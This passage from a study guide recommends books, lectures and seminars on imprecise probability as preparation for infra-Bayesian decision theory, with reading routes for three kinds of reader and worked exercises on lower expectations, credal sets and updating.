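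*Lower Previsions* (2014), by Matthias Troffaes and Gert de Cooman, is a systematic, graduate-level mathematical treatment. It starts from the gambles a person accepts and derives prices from them. The first half is a good reference for finitely additive probabilities and the Choquet integral. A newcomer can skip the second half, which extends the theory to unbounded gambles, because the main infra-Bayesian papers assume bounded payoffs.

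Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) still contains the fullest defence of the theory, but it is long and out of print. The chapters on coherence and on why probabilities should be imprecise are worth finding in a library, but those on statistical models have little connection with infra-Bayesian work. SIPTA lists Walley's book as one of three historical reference works that are still relevant, but the other two, by Kurt Weichselberger and Vladimir Kuznetsov, exist only in German and Russian.

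Martin's longer list, NC State's *Imprecise probability books*, adds an open-access volume, *Uncertainty in Engineering* (2022). It also adds several books on random sets and Dempster–Shafer theory, which someone heading for infra-Bayesianism can skip.

None of these books will prepare a reader for regret bounds, so someone who comes from imprecise probability still has to study bandits. The parts of Lattimore and Szepesvári's book that are on Kosoy's list are a reasonable way to do it.

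### Lectures, schools and seminars

Lectures may be a better first step than a book, because many come with exercises. The main source is the SIPTA School, a week of introductory lectures that SIPTA has held every two years since 2004. It is small, with 47 participants and 7 lecturers at Ghent in 2024.

The most recent summer school took place in Munich from 27 to 31 July 2026. It covered foundations, philosophy, decision making, statistics and machine learning, and ended with a practical session. The lecture materials are online (LMU Munich, *2026 Summer School on Imprecise Probabilities in Munich*, 2026).

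The first day's lectures come close to the short introduction that a newcomer needs. *Imprecise probability foundations* (Quaeghebeur, 2026) begins with ordinary probability and its interpretations, and reaches probability intervals at 11:40. The timetable has 3 hours and 35 minutes of teaching from then until the end of the day, including 50 minutes on desirable gambles, which infra-Bayesian papers do not use. Someone who already knows probability could start at the intervals, skip desirable gambles, and finish in under three hours, plus time for the exercises.

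Ignacio Montes's introduction from the 2020 SIPTA School suits self-study because solutions to its exercises are published, along with slides and two videos. For a reader who wants to understand robust decision processes, the 2024 school had a lecture on imprecise stochastic processes by Alexander Erreygers and Michael Kupper, available as two sets of slides and a video. Troffaes's lecture on decisions, also from 2024, comes with notebooks of runnable code. One notebook demonstrates Wald's theorem, which says roughly that every undominated strategy can be obtained from a Bayesian analysis by varying the prior.

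Krikamol Muandet teaches a course for machine-learning researchers, CISPA's *Imprecise Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2026). It starts on 16 October 2026 at a research centre in Saarbrücken, and people can register to follow it by Zoom. It covers foundations and applications, including reinforcement learning, and has written and coding exercises. Muandet Lab's *ipml-course* files contain lectures from the course. The fifth, on convex sets of probabilities, and the sixth, on decisions, are the ones to read. The third and fourth, on possibility theory and Dempster–Shafer belief functions, can wait.

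Martin's videos are free too, but much of his course is about his own approach to statistical inference. His decision theory lecture of 17 November 2022 is the most useful for this purpose. It compares making choices with no probabilities, with a single distribution, and with imprecise probabilities, where it uses Choquet integrals.

SIPTA also runs a free online seminar about once a month and posts the recordings. Marnix Suilen's talk of May 2026 is probably the closest to infra-Bayesian work. Suilen introduces robust decision processes in which the agent cannot see the true state, and explains how to optimise against the worst distribution in a set. A philosopher might prefer Jason Konek's talk of November 2024, on what the debate between evidential and causal decision theory implies for desirable gambles. That debate is about cases such as Newcomb's problem, where an act may be evidence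 about the state of the world.

The society's ISIPTA conferences are mainly for researchers in the field, but some have included tutorials for beginners. De Cooman's gentle introduction began as one of these tutorials, and Miranda gave another on coherent lower previsions.

### Routes for three kinds of reader

The routes below are judgements based on what the papers use and what each reader is likely to know. The study times are guesses for someone studying part-time.

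**A mathematician** can take the most direct route, reading Miranda's survey as far as the correspondence between prices and credal sets, then parts two, three and five of Gelb's series. This should take about a week. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* is then a good first research text, because its hypotheses are linear equations and its geometry is easy to draw. The longer route takes several months and adds the first half of Troffaes and de Cooman, Kreyszig's first four chapters if functional analysis is new, and parts II, III and V of *Bandit Algorithms*. With that background, the founding posts should be hard but readable. The next step is the 2023 paper by Foster, Golowich and Han on the decision-estimation coefficient, which is on Kosoy's list, followed by Appel and Kosoy's version for credal sets.

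**A machine-learning researcher** usually knows decision processes and regret but needs practice with sets of distributions. A short route would be Muandet's fifth and sixth lectures, then parts three and four of Gelb's series, and then the introduction and examples in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. A longer route could start with Montes's exercises and chapter 8 of Augustin's book, continue with Suilen's talk and Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, and end with Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds.

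*Credal Learning Theory* (2024) may appeal to this reader because it extends the classical error bounds of statistical learning theory, but it deals with prediction rather than with agents that act. It uses a credal set, estimated from several training sets, to model how the source of the data may vary. "Realizability" also has a different meaning in statistical learning theory, where it usually means that some available predictor makes no errors, not that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment.

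**A philosopher** has the strongest reason to begin with imprecise probability, since that literature contains most of the arguments about whether rational belief should be imprecise. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry and Quaeghebeur's slides on intervals and credal sets are good reading for the first week. Part one of Gelb's series then gives the motivation for infra-Bayesianism, and part three gives the definitions. A philosopher can leave the topology in part three for later, but not Hanany and Klibanoff's pair of urn problems, which show why the choice of update rule matters.

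The longer route for a philosopher adds Walley on coherence, chapter 8 of Augustin's book and Konek's talk. Chapter 17 of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, also on Kosoy's list, is an accessible introduction to decision processes. Parts two and five of Gelb's series should be manageable after that. Someone who cares about rational belief but not learning agents can stop before the Russell and Norvig chapter.

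### Exercises that show when to move on

The extra material for Quaeghebeur's lectures includes a quick test of ordinary probability. Two independent variables, X₁ and X₂, equal 0 with probabilities 1/2 and 1/5. When X₂ is 0, a third variable X₃ equals 0 with probability 1/3 if X₁ is 0 and 1/5 if X₁ is 1. The task is to find the probability that X₁ is 0 given that X₂ and X₃ are both 0, which is (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/5) = 5/8. Anyone who finds this difficult should review conditional probability before studying sets of distributions.

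A second exercise, adapted from the opening example of Quaeghebeur's main lecture, tests understanding of lower expectations and maximin. Eight people give blood samples, and a doctor must choose between two treatments whose effectiveness depends on blood group.

| Blood group | People in the sample | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| AB | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
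| O | 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If the sample frequencies are the probabilities, the expected effectiveness is 0.45 for treatment 1 and 0.4625 for treatment 2. If the doctor has only a test that cannot tell A from B, she knows that A and B together have probability 5/8, but not how to divide it between them. What are the lower and upper expectations of each treatment in that case, and would it help to toss a coin?

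Both treatments have an expected effectiveness between 0.425 and 0.4875, so they tie under maximin. Treatment 1 does worst if all of the 5/8 belongs to group A, and treatment 2 does worst if it all belongs to group B. Choosing by a fair coin toss gives an expected effectiveness of about 0.456 however the 5/8 is divided. A reader who can explain why the toss helps is ready for part three of Gelb's series.

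Mathematicians should also try to prove, without looking it up, that a coherent lower expectation on finitely many states comes from exactly one credal set, and then find the step that fails without homogeneity. Another of Quaeghebeur's exercises shows why strong independence needs a convex hull. In it, one variable equals 0 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and an independent one is negative with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2. Averaging the product distribution at the two lower ends with the one at the two upper ends gives "0 and negative" a probability of 0.2. Under that average, the separate probabilities are 0.5 and 0.375, and their product is 0.1875, so the average of two product distributions is not always a product distribution.

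For a machine-learning researcher, a good test is to recover the value of always running the machine that may break down. In the worst case, the values w and b of a working and a broken machine satisfy

w = 1 + 0.9(0.7w + 0.3b),

b = 0.9(0.4w + 0.6b).

The solution has w ≈ 6.30. It is harder to explain why this value is too low if a single fixed factor governs both breakdowns and repairs. A reader who can explain this understands rectangularity well enough to read the papers on robust reinforcement learning.

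Readers can test their understanding of the infra-Bayesian update on the urn with 30 red balls and 60 blue or yellow ones. The exercise is to find the updated values of bets on red and blue when yellow pays 1/4 and the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. Only the two extreme distributions need checking. If there are no blue balls, the a-measure has mass 1/3 on red and an offset of 1/6. If there are no yellow balls, it has mass 1/3 on red and 2/3 on blue, with no offset. The lowest values are 1/3 for the bet on red, 1/6 for the bet on blue and 1/2 for a sure payoff of 1. A sure payoff of 0 has a lowest value of 0, so dividing by 1/2 gives updated values of 2/3 for red and 1/3 for blue. A reader who gets these numbers can start on part five of Gelb's series or on the founding posts.

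Philosophers can test their understanding of near-ignorance with Quaeghebeur's exercise on coloured balls. Five draws from an urn give red, green, red, white and white. With s = 2, the probability that the next ball is black or white lies between 2/7 and 4/7. The follow-up question is why this range would never narrow if the observer had even a very small chance of mistaking any colour for any other. A reader who can answer it is ready for the debate about belief inertia.
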